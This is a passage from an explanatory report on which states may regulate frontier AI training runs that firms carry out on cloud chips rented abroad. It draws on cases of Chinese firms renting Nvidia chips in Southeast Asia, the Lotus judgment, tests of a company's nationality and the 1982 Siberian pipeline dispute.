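# Jurisdiction over firms and nationals that train frontier AI on rented computers abroad

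## What does it mean to train AI on computers rented abroad?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need thousands of specialised chips, which they can rent in other countries. At least one Shanghai company has trained a model in Jakarta on machines that belong to an Indonesian telecoms operator. This matters to any government that wants to limit how powerful AI models become, because a state can generally send police or inspectors only to places on its own territory. A limit that covers only data centres at home would miss training that the state's companies do abroad. The legal problem is jurisdiction, meaning which states may make rules for the training, which of them can enforce those rules, and whether a state is responsible for what its companies do on another state's soil. No international agreement limits AI training yet, so the practical experience comes from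 other fields, mainly the United States' attempts to control who gets advanced chips.

### Training and its size

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. The chips run the model on a portion of the training data, measure the error in its predictions, adjust each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeat this with the next portion, often for weeks or months. The result is a file that engineers can copy and send like any other. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time.

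Researchers call the computing power used in training "compute" and measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers. The total for a run is the number of chips, times each chip's top speed in operations per second, times the number of seconds, times the share of that top speed the chips actually reach. Laws that single out frontier runs often use a FLOP threshold, such as 10^26. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of the H100 made by the American company Nvidia, would take more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold. A frontier run therefore needs many thousands of chips, wired closely together and working on the same model.

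Estimates of a country's compute use a different unit. They count chips and convert each type into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its top speed with the H100's. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains this method and notes that it leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the more advanced H200, yet it is arguably better than the H100 at answering users' questions with a trained model.

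### How a firm rents chips it never touches

A cloud provider buys, houses, powers and cools servers, and sells time on them to customers who log in over the internet. A weapon that has to carry its own computer needs the physical chip, but Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud access is more than sufficient for training a frontier model. Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, also reports that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity in contracts of five to seven years. A contract that long is in effect a lease on a large part of a data centre.

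The firm sends its training data and program to the data centre, runs the training there, and copies the finished weights home. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that Chinese firms cannot import the chips but can export their data, train the model abroad and import it back. The provider may have little idea what the chips computed. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, according to Tan, although they have the technical means to do so.

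A firm can also put its own server cabinets in someone else's building abroad, but then it has to buy the chips, and export law applies to the sale. The US Commerce Department said in a notice posted on 31 May 2026 that it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips going to entities headquartered in China, even if those entities were outside China (*US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). The worry, according to Quartz (2026), was that Chinese AI companies had bought restricted chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A firm that rents computers doesn't buy the chips, and for years US export rules allowed this.

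### Four states in one training run

Suppose a firm from state A wants to train a large model. It sets up a subsidiary, which rents a data centre in state C run by a cloud provider from state B. The data centre's chips fall under the export law of state D because a company there designed them.

- **State A is the home state**, the state whose national the firm doing the training is. The people who plan the run probably work there, and the parent company has its offices and bank accounts there.
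- **State B is the provider's state.** The provider's managers answer to its courts, and the customer records may be there too.
- **State C is the host state**, where the data centre stands. Its officials can walk into the building or cut off the electricity.
- **State D is the supplier state.** It decided on what terms the chips could leave, and it can refuse to let more of them follow.

A subsidiary registered in state C complicates this, because on paper it is a local company renting from a local data centre, and only its ownership connects it to state A. The US notice of May 2026 addressed this by using the location of a company's headquarters.

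### The documented cases

The best-known cases all involve Chinese firms and American chips. They are known mostly through newspaper investigations that rely on unnamed sources, and the details have changed as other outlets repeated them.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation that US rules keep out of China, through a data centre in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal traced the chain of sales in November 2025, and PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* summarises it. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Inspur, a Chinese firm that Washington put on its trade blacklist in 2023, owns a third of Aivres' parent company. Aivres sold 32 server racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, whose customer was INF Tech. A company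 in Jakarta operates the chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* makes clear, so PC Gamer is wrong to write that they "made their way to China". The lawyers Tom's Hardware cites call the arrangement legal. INF Tech builds AI for finance and science, and Tan judges the cluster big enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too small to train a new one.

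Tencent, the owner of WeChat, is a larger customer, but the evidence about its deal is less certain. Tan writes that it struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The original Financial Times report, quoted in Wccftech's *China's Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*, is more careful. It says that Datasection, a Tokyo company, won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. According to the report, people familiar with the matter named the customer as Tencent, which deals with Datasection through a third party. The chips also don't appear to be all B200s. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, describes 10,000 of the newer B300 in Sydney and a separate purchase of 5,000 B200s. When Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive about Tencent, he answered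 "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, have gone furthest in training large models this way. In 2025, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that both companies were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, which The Irish Times reprinted. Neither company commented. Data centres had multiplied in Singapore and Malaysia because of Chinese demand, and Chinese companies usually leased them from non-Chinese owners. ByteDance has since planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company, Aolani, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's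 $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Aolani had previously operated about $100 million of hardware. Nvidia said it had no objection.

A firm needs little to move a training run abroad. In the smallest case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, according to Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Journal found no law that they appeared to have broken. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, refers to "smuggled data", which goes further than the reporting supports. However, the entry also lists a Malaysian news report from the same week that a ministry was looking into a possible breach.

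The four roles fall out differently from case to case:

| Arrangement | Home state | Provider's state | Host state | Supplier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, through Indosat | China | Indonesia | Indonesia | United States |
| Tencent (reported), through Datasection | China | Japan | Japan and Australia | United States |
| ByteDance, through Aolani | China | Malaysia | Malaysia | United States |
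| ByteDance, through Oracle's cluster in Johor | China | United States | Malaysia | United States |

Only Tencent's use of the Sydney chips would involve four different states. In the Oracle cluster, which ChinaTalk treats as the largest unknown in its count of Chinese compute abroad, an American provider serves a Chinese customer from a site in Malaysia, so the United States holds two of the four roles.

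### How much of China's compute is rented

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Business Standard. A Russian summary of the study, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, puts rented capacity at about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. Those figures work out to 22% and 32%.

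Other estimates give a similar number of rented chips but different shares of China's total compute. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated rented compute at 1.03 million H100-equivalents (plausible range 0.6 to 1.8 million), more than a third of a Chinese total of 2.8 million. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at about a fifth. The number of rented chips had risen only slightly, to roughly 1.2 million, so the share must have fallen because ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the chips that China holds itself. The article also argues that the overall share understates the value of renting, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones and make up a third of the compute fit for training the most advanced models.

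These are all rough estimates. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only give a range, from 0.67 million H100-equivalents, the amount documented in press reports, to 9 million, nearly everything on the rental market. King thinks the low end is more likely if the reports are accurate.

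There is also some doubt about what the rented chips are used for. ChinaTalk's April article suggested that delays between China and the data centres would keep Chinese firms from using them for large-scale training. That seems wrong, because in training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, so the engineers' distance from them matters little. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has since found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. According to Business Standard, one of the four is DeepSeek, which the Financial Times had named in 2025 as the exception that trained in China. DePue's finding doesn't establish how much training happens abroad, though, because the developers could have used either smuggled or rented Blackwells.

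### Where AI chips are, and who owns them

Few countries could host such a run. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) counted the sites of nine large public cloud companies, which together hold about 70% of the world market. For each country, it examines how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip makers. These three measures correspond to the host state, the provider's state and the supplier state in the example above.

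The Oxford study found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were spread over 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. American companies supply more than 95% of the AI chips, according to Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian account of the study, and only the United States and China have their own chip makers. The count leaves out clusters that no public cloud company runs, so it probably misses some sites.

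American companies also hold most of the hardware. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, King estimates that cloud providers headquartered in the United States hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Some of that hardware is abroad. Tan puts American cloud companies' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, a scale well beyond any of the Chinese rentals above. Tan expects much of the region's capacity to go to Chinese customers, and the investment figure is not evidence that an American developer has trained a frontier model there. If one did, the United States would be the home state, the provider's state and the supplier state, while a host such as Malaysia would be connected to the training only through the site and its power supply.

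None of these measures covers the tenant's nationality. A government can find out fairly easily that a data centre in Johor exists and, with some work, who owns it and whose chips are inside. It is much harder to find out whose model is training there on a given day.

### From chip rules to limits on training

The Chinese firms went abroad to get chips. The Financial Times' sources said offshore training had increased steadily after April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict sales of the H20. A data-centre operator in Singapore called the region the obvious choice because the best chips were there and using them was legal. None of the accounts mentions a Chinese limit on training as a reason to leave. If anything, Chinese rules gave firms a reason to stay. Companies may not send private data out of the country, so a developer adapting a model to a Chinese client's own data has to do the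 work in China.

Events after the supply tightened fit the same explanation. A new US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Within weeks there were reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases because it lacked chips, and that data centres in Asia had idle capacity (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*).

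A limit on training would give firms a different reason to move. Suppose two rival states each agree to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP on their own soil. A firm from one of them could rent computers in a third country outside the agreement, and the other state would have no obvious way to learn of the run before the model appeared. The other state might well foresee this and refuse to sign. Some Americans already oppose slowing down because they think China would not. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". With a lead that short, a single undeclared run abroad by a rival could matter a great deal.

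The existing cases only partly support that fear. They are good evidence that a firm can easily move a small training run abroad, since four engineers with luggage did it. ByteDance's plan for 36,000 chips at Aolani, if it goes ahead, would show the same for a far larger run. The cases are weaker evidence of how firms would behave under a limit set by their own government. INF Tech, Alibaba and ByteDance were avoiding another country's export law, and Beijing had no reason to stop them. A firm that trained abroad to get round its own government's limit would be defying the state where its managers live and its parent company is registered.

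## Which states may make rules for a training run that crosses borders?

A government that limits training at home will probably want the limit to apply to its companies abroad, and international law generally allows this because the home state may make rules for its own companies wherever they act. The host state may make rules for what happens in its data centres, so a run like the one in the four-state example falls under at least two governments. The provider's state also has a claim, mostly over the cloud company, and the supplier state has one mostly over the chips, but both have much less claim over the training itself.

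### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers because international law treats each of them differently. The Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 2018, contains the standard American definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for people, property or conduct, such as a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, mainly through courts, for example by trying a company that broke the ban. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to obey the law, for example by searching that company's data centre.

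Enforcement jurisdiction has the strictest limits. A state may not arrest people, seize evidence or inspect buildings in another country without that country's permission. Prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules, reaches much further, so a home state can validly forbid a training run abroad even though its inspectors have no right to enter the data centre.

Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law* that adjudication matters mostly in private lawsuits. A court normally applies its own state's law in a criminal case, but it may apply another country's law in a civil case. In 2021, for example, a Dutch appeal court decided under Nigerian law whether Shell was liable for an oil leak in Nigeria. People harmed by a model that a firm trained abroad might similarly sue the firm in its home courts, even if the law of the host state governed their claim.

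The rules on jurisdiction are mostly customary law, meaning that they come from what states do and accept as legally binding. Treaties cover jurisdiction over particular crimes, such as torture and corruption, but no general treaty sets out the rules, so lawyers still cite the Lotus case, which arose from a ship collision in 1926.

### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas. The Boz-Kourt broke in two and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer who had been on watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

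France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The Court agreed with Turkey and drew a distinction that lawyers still use. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. But when a state applies its laws at home to what people did abroad, international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion", subject only to specific prohibitions.

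The Court also relied on a narrower reason, that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. It observed that courts in many countries regard a crime as committed at home if one of its constituent elements, and especially its effects, took place there. It found no rule against this, even when the accused had been elsewhere at the time.

Taken literally, the broader reasoning would let any state make rules for any training run in the world, but governments don't usually act as if it did. Ryngaert finds that their practice is closer to a draft convention that Harvard researchers published in 1935, under which a state needs a positive ground for its claim. The Fourth Restatement also requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that its drafters did not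 define the phrase, though he accepts that what counts as genuine depends heavily on the subject. Scholars are still reassessing the Lotus judgment, including 和仁 (2026) in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*. The dispute matters less than it might seem for training abroad, because a state with a recognised ground satisfies both views unless a specific rule forbids its claim.

### The recognised grounds

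Territory is the least controversial ground for jurisdiction. A state may make rules for acts that begin on its soil (subjective territoriality) and for acts that are completed there (objective territoriality). A person who fires a gun across a border commits a crime in both countries. It is less clear how much of the act must happen in a state's territory. American courts have accepted very slight connections, such as emails that passed through a server in the United States or a dollar payment that a bank in New York cleared. Ryngaert considers such claims problematic because people cannot foresee that the laws of a country they never dealt with will apply to them, but he reports hardly any international protest against the claims. Most tenants could create such a connection without noticing, by paying their rent in dollars or routing data through a third country.

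Some states go further and claim jurisdiction over acts abroad because of their effects at home. The usual example is a cartel that agrees on prices in one country and raises them in another. An American court endorsed this idea in 1945, and the EU's highest court accepted a version of it in a 2017 case about the chip maker Intel. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* extends jurisdiction to conduct that has or is intended to have a "substantial effect" within the territory. Competition cases based on effects repeatedly caused friction between the United States and Europe in the second half of the twentieth century. Ryngaert doubts that an effect alone is enough for jurisdiction in criminal law.

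Nationality lets a state make rules for its citizens and companies wherever they act, and other states largely accept this. Ryngaert thinks the traditional explanation, that nationals owe their state loyalty in return for its protection, is not enough by itself. He adds that a host state may reasonably expect a home state to take some responsibility for what its nationals do in the host's territory. Home states have relied on nationality to require their companies to check foreign supply chains for human rights abuses, and other states have protested little.

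Many states use nationality jurisdiction only for serious crimes, or only for acts that are also crimes where they happened. Ryngaert finds no sign that international law requires this restraint. A home state could therefore punish its company for a training run that was legal in the host state. Its legal basis would be weaker if it treated a foreign subsidiary as its own national, as the United States does in its sanctions on Cuba over other governments' objections.

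The protective principle covers foreign acts that threaten a state's security or the working of its government, even if they have no direct effect on its territory. Espionage and counterfeiting the currency are the classic cases. International law doesn't fix a list of threats, so states largely decide what endangers them. China's 2020 security law for Hong Kong applies to offences that non-residents commit outside the city, and China's foreign ministry defended this by pointing out that other countries use the same principle. If a security measure also restricts trade, a World Trade Organization panel may examine it. In a 2019 case about Russian transit restrictions, a panel ruled that a government must describe its security interests well enough to show that they are real.

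Two other grounds for jurisdiction have little to do with training. A state may sometimes punish crimes against its citizens abroad, and any state may prosecute a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, that concern all states. A rarer ground, preventing evasion, looks more useful. EU financial regulation, for instance, applies to arrangements abroad that have no real business purpose and exist only to avoid EU rules. A similar rule for AI would fit a shell company that a developer set up abroad purely to avoid a training limit. It probably wouldn't fit an ordinary lease of a foreign data centre, since the tenant can usually say it went there for the best chips.

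### Where a training run takes place

Training most naturally counts as taking place where the chips are, because the computation, the power use and the evidence are all there.

Getty Images, the photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI in England for copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability tried to get the case thrown out, arguing that all the computers it had used for training were outside the United Kingdom, according to The Global Legal Post's *High Court allows Getty Images’ IP dispute with Stability AI to go to trial*. Both sides agreed that Stability had its main place of business in the UK and that some of its developers worked there, and Getty inferred from facts like these that some of the training had taken place there too. The judge, Joanna Smith, said in 2023 that the evidence in front of her would give "strong support"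 to Stability's version, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, but she let the claim go to trial.

By the 2025 trial, Getty had accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and had dropped that part of its case, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world* explains that Getty had difficulty proving that any copying took place in the UK, such as pictures being downloaded onto hardware there. The judge commented that Getty might be able to sue "where the Model was in fact trained" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The same article says the court dismissed the training claim because the training happened elsewhere, but Getty had already dropped that claim. No English court has therefore decided whether a model counts as trained in London when the team is there but its computers are in America.

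International law leaves each state to define the elements of its own offences, as long as a genuine connection remains. A legislature could make it an offence to order, direct or pay for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, whereas the unlawful act in copyright is making a copy. A manager who approved the run in an office in state A would then have committed at least part of the offence there, wherever the chips were. Engineers usually also monitor a large run, restart it when machines fail and change its settings, all of which they can do from home. A rule drafted this way would cover foreign staff and companies that directed a run from state A, as well as state A's own nationals.

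Staff can travel, however, and when the four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with their training data, most of the work of directing the run moved with them. China would have had only a weak territorial claim over what they did there. Its best claim would have been that they were Chinese citizens working for a Chinese company.

Some laws apply where people use a model, regardless of where its developer trained it. The EU's AI Act covers every general-purpose model placed on the European market, wherever its provider is based. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that, to prevent circumvention, the Act also covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU. A state can use access to its market to make demands about how a model was trained, but a firm that never offers the model there can ignore them. Getty made a related argument about imports, claiming that Stable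 Diffusion's weights were an infringing article that Stability had brought into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an article, but held that the weights were not an infringing copy, according to AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. An appeal was pending in May 2026.

For a limit on training, the locations of the chips and of the people directing the run matter most, because they connect a state to the run before the model exists, whereas the place of use matters only afterwards. The location of the chips should also be easier to prove than it was for Getty, if investigators can get the cloud provider's records. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on the use of finished models, describes cloud platforms that already keep a customer's processing and audit logs in a chosen region. If providers did the same for training, the logs would be in the host state.

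### The four states and their claims

State C, the host state, has an excellent territorial claim because the whole computation happens there. State A, the firm's home state, has a good one if its law covers directing a training run and the firm's staff direct the run from there. State B, the cloud provider's state, has only a weak territorial link unless the provider manages the servers or signs the contracts from its head office. State D, the supplier state, can set conditions on chips that leave its territory, but its territorial link is mostly historical once the chips are in state C. If a factory in another country made the chips and shipped them straight to state C, state D never had that link.

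Nationality gives state A its strongest claim, over both the parent company and any of state A's citizens who work on the run. How far state A's authority extends to the firm's subsidiary in state C depends on how a state decides which companies are its nationals. Nationality also gives state B full authority over the provider. State B can forbid the provider to serve certain customers or order it to keep records, but these rules don't make the customer a national of state B. State D can likewise restrict whom its chip companies sell to. None of the grounds in Ryngaert's account depends on the origin of goods, so state D cannot claim to govern a training run just because the chips came from state D.

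State B's claim could reach a lot of hardware if state B is the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, drawn from public sources. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. The figures are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment is only a proxy for computing power, and more than half of the projects had no identified operator. They still suggest that a country can host a data centre whose operator is subject to US law.

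The effects ground adds little for any of the four. A training run produces a file of weights, which has little effect on anyone until somebody releases, sells or steals it. A government acting earlier would have to rely on a prediction about what the model might do. The effects ground fits better when a firm trains a model to sell it in a particular country, since the firm then intends an effect there.

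State D's main ground for jurisdiction is security. It can argue that a rival's use of state D's most advanced chips threatens its defence, and international law gives it wide latitude to make that judgement. However, the Third Restatement refers to conduct "directed against the security of the state", and a company training a commercial chatbot isn't directing its conduct against state D the way a spy does. The argument would be much stronger for a military model.

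| State | Best grounds | Over whom or what | Claim over the training itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, home state | Nationality; territory if staff direct the run from there | The firm and its citizens; the subsidiary is disputed | Strong |
| B, provider's state | Nationality | The cloud provider, not its customer | Indirect, through the provider |
| C, host state | Territory; nationality of the local subsidiary | Everyone and everything in the data centre | Strong |
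| D, supplier state | Security; territory for exports from its soil; nationality of the chip maker | The chips and the companies that sell them | Weak, unless the model threatens its security |
| A state where people use the model | Territory | Sale and use of the finished model | Weak before release |
| A rival state with no other link | Effects; security | Nobody directly | Weak |

The main problem for a treaty is that the state with the most to lose from a training run may have no good claim to jurisdiction over anyone involved. If a firm from state A trains a forbidden model in state C, a rival state in that position would need either A or C to act.

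### When the claims collide

International law has no settled rule that ranks these claims. A claim based on territory does not formally outrank one based on nationality, and if state A forbids a run that state C welcomes, both may be within their rights. In criminal cases the territorial state often takes priority in practice, because it may find it easier to arrest the suspect. The state that hosts the data centre would have a similar advantage.

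From the 1970s some US courts in competition cases weighed the interests of the United States against those of other countries, and applied American law only if the American interest was strong enough. The Third Restatement treated this reasonableness test as a requirement of international law. The Fourth Restatement concludes that states do not in fact follow such a rule, and treats reasonableness as a matter of comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws when they interpret their own. Ryngaert agrees that states do not follow the rule, and his earlier research found only two decisions that supported the old view, one German and one American. He still thinks that a duty to be reasonable may follow from general principles of law, such as proportionality and the ban on abusing a right, but few governments argue on that basis.

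Courts have often applied their own state's law when that state had a clear connection to the case, even if another state also had an interest in it. In the Wood Pulp case of 1988, the EU's highest court rejected the argument that comity limited the Community's competition rules. In Hartford Fire (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurance companies that British law already regulated, and found no conflict between the two countries' laws. Justice Scalia objected that the majority gave too little weight to British interests.

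That reasoning would support a home state that limits training abroad. If state A bans runs above 10^26 FLOP and state C merely allows them, the firm can comply with both states' laws by not training the model. State C's law doesn't force anyone to break state A's, though state C may dislike losing the business.

Demands for records are more likely to cause a real conflict. State B might order its cloud provider to report on a tenant in state C, whose privacy law forbids the provider to disclose the information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) predicts this kind of conflict if the United States alone requires reports on foreign customers, and expects it to be sharper for AI because the weights are valuable and strategically important.

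A home state could reduce such conflicts by writing into its law an exemption for runs in any host state that has an equivalent limit, much as some laws recognise foreign rules as adequate. The host state can also agree to hand a case over. After the downing of flight MH17, Ukraine and the Netherlands signed an agreement that let Dutch courts try the killing of victims who were not Dutch.

Ryngaert warns that powerful states can stretch the accepted grounds for jurisdiction at the expense of weaker ones, which may not object openly. A host country like Malaysia needs both American chips and Chinese customers, so its silence about another government's rules would be poor evidence that it accepted them.

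### Authority that a state has not used

A state's authority over its nationals abroad has no effect until its legislature uses it. In the United States, that authority is old and well established. In Blackmer v. United States (1932), the Supreme Court upheld a contempt fine against an American living in France who had refused an order to come home and testify in a criminal trial. A statute required citizens abroad to obey such orders. Blackmer was still a citizen, so Congress could impose duties on him, and the fine could be collected from his property in the United States.

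US courts presume that an Act of Congress applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. They follow this presumption even if applying the statute abroad would not conflict with any foreign law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in RJR Nabisco v. European Community (2016). Courts now first ask whether the statute clearly covers conduct abroad. If it doesn't, they ask whether the conduct that the statute focuses on happened in the United States.

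The second step can exclude cases with a real American connection. In Morrison v. National Australia Bank (2010), investors who had bought shares in Australia alleged fraud committed partly in Florida. The Supreme Court rejected their claim, holding that the statute focused on the purchase and sale of securities and that these purchases had taken place abroad.

A vaguely worded American limit on AI training could fail for the same reason. Suppose Congress banned "training a model above 10^26 FLOP" without saying where the ban applied. A company that ran its training in Johor from an office in California could argue that the statute focuses on the computation, which took place in Malaysia. Congress could prevent this by extending the ban to runs that American companies carry out abroad, or by banning directing a run from the United States. If its wording were clear, American courts would have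 to apply the statute even if it conflicted with international law.

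## Which firms and people count as a state's own?

In the four-state example, state A's authority over the subsidiary that rents the computers depends on which state the subsidiary belongs to, and international law has no single test for that. If state A's limit on training covers only companies registered in state A, it doesn't apply to the subsidiary. If the limit covers every company that a state A firm owns, it applies to the subsidiary, but state C may object that state A is regulating one of state C's companies.

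### Tests of a company's nationality

The simplest test is the place of incorporation, meaning the state under whose law the company is registered. The company normally has its registered office, or official address, in the same state. The International Court of Justice relied on both in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970. Barcelona Traction was a company registered in Canada whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia, and a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain, saying that most of the shareholders were Belgian. The Court held that the right to bring such a claim belonged to the company's own state, Canada. It also checked that the link with Canada was real, noting that the company had kept its accounts and share register there and that its board had met there for many years.

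The case concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring a claim against another state on behalf of its nationals, so it does not directly settle whom a state may regulate. Governments and courts have also used other tests. Several European countries have traditionally looked at a company's real seat, the place from which its managers run it. Other tests are who owns or controls the company, and where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of owners, has its headquarters. The US rule on remote access to chips uses this last test and covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster.

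| Test | Nationality of the subsidiary in state C | How the firm could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation and registered office | C | Register a different company |
| Real seat | A if managers there run it, otherwise C | Move the managers |
| Ownership or control | A | Sell enough shares to outside partners |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | A | Move the whole group's head office |

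The choice of test matters for the companies that already train abroad. The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are Chinese by headquarters but not by place of incorporation, because all three are registered in the Cayman Islands. ByteDance's status under an ownership test is also doubtful, since it has said that global investors own about 60% of it. China can avoid most of this difficulty because the groups also have operating companies and thousands of staff in China.

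In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules of international law, proposed an exception for shell companies. Under its draft, a company belongs to a state other than the one where it is registered if that state's nationals control it, its management and financial control are both there, and it does no substantial business where it is registered. A subsidiary that exists only on paper would fit this description. A subsidiary registered in state C that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a data centre there could argue that it does substantial business in that state.

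### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In 1982 the United States applied the ownership test to companies in allied countries. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments wanted the gas and did not join in. In June 1982 Reagan extended the restrictions to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences and to any company, wherever organised, that American citizens, residents or companies owned or controlled.

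The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, protested on 12 August that this was unlawful. It cited Barcelona Traction for the view that a company's nationality depends on its place of incorporation and registered office, and argued that this was a general principle that applied beyond diplomatic protection. It also rejected the other possible grounds:

- **Security.** The US government had based the measures on the foreign policy section of its export law and had not used the section on national security.
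- **Effects.** European exports to the Soviet Union had no direct and substantial effect inside the United States.
- **Origin.** "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", so a European firm did not come under American law by owning American products.

The protest added that American law penalised US companies for joining other countries' boycotts, and that Washington was now asking European companies to do much the same thing.

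Britain had already responded on 30 June with an order under a 1980 law that let ministers forbid British firms to obey foreign trade measures. Peter Rees, the trade minister, told Parliament about the order in July, according to Hansard (1982), the parliamentary record. France went further and ordered Dresser (France), a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had promised. Employees who refused could face penalties.

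According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), three of the 21 compressors left for the port of Riga on a Soviet ship on 26 August. Two hours later the US Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser (France) off from all American goods and technology, and got it the same day. It later narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment. Firms in Italy, Scotland and West Germany received similar orders, some only because they had built American rotors into their turbines.

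The American government argued that actual control mattered more than formalities. It had some evidence of control, since the president of the Dresser group's compressor business had the authority to tell the French company whether to obey the French order. But its position was in tension with Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano, which the Supreme Court decided in the same month that Reagan extended the rules. The Court held that a New York company wholly owned by a Japanese one was American because it was incorporated in New York.

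A law review note, *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, concluded that Congress had clearly meant export controls to cover foreign subsidiaries. Even if that is right, it settles only the question of American law. Dresser sued, but the judges refused to suspend the order and did not decide whether the United States had jurisdiction. Washington withdrew the restrictions in November 1982, so no American court ruled on the point.

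### The Sensor judgment

A Dutch court did rule on it. A French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor Nederland, was incorporated and based in the Netherlands, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.* Sensor had an American parent and refused to deliver because of the embargo, so the French company sued.

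On 17 September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. It found that Dutch law governed the contract, then considered whether it should still give effect to the American embargo. It started from the rule that a state may not regulate acts outside its borders unless an exception applies.

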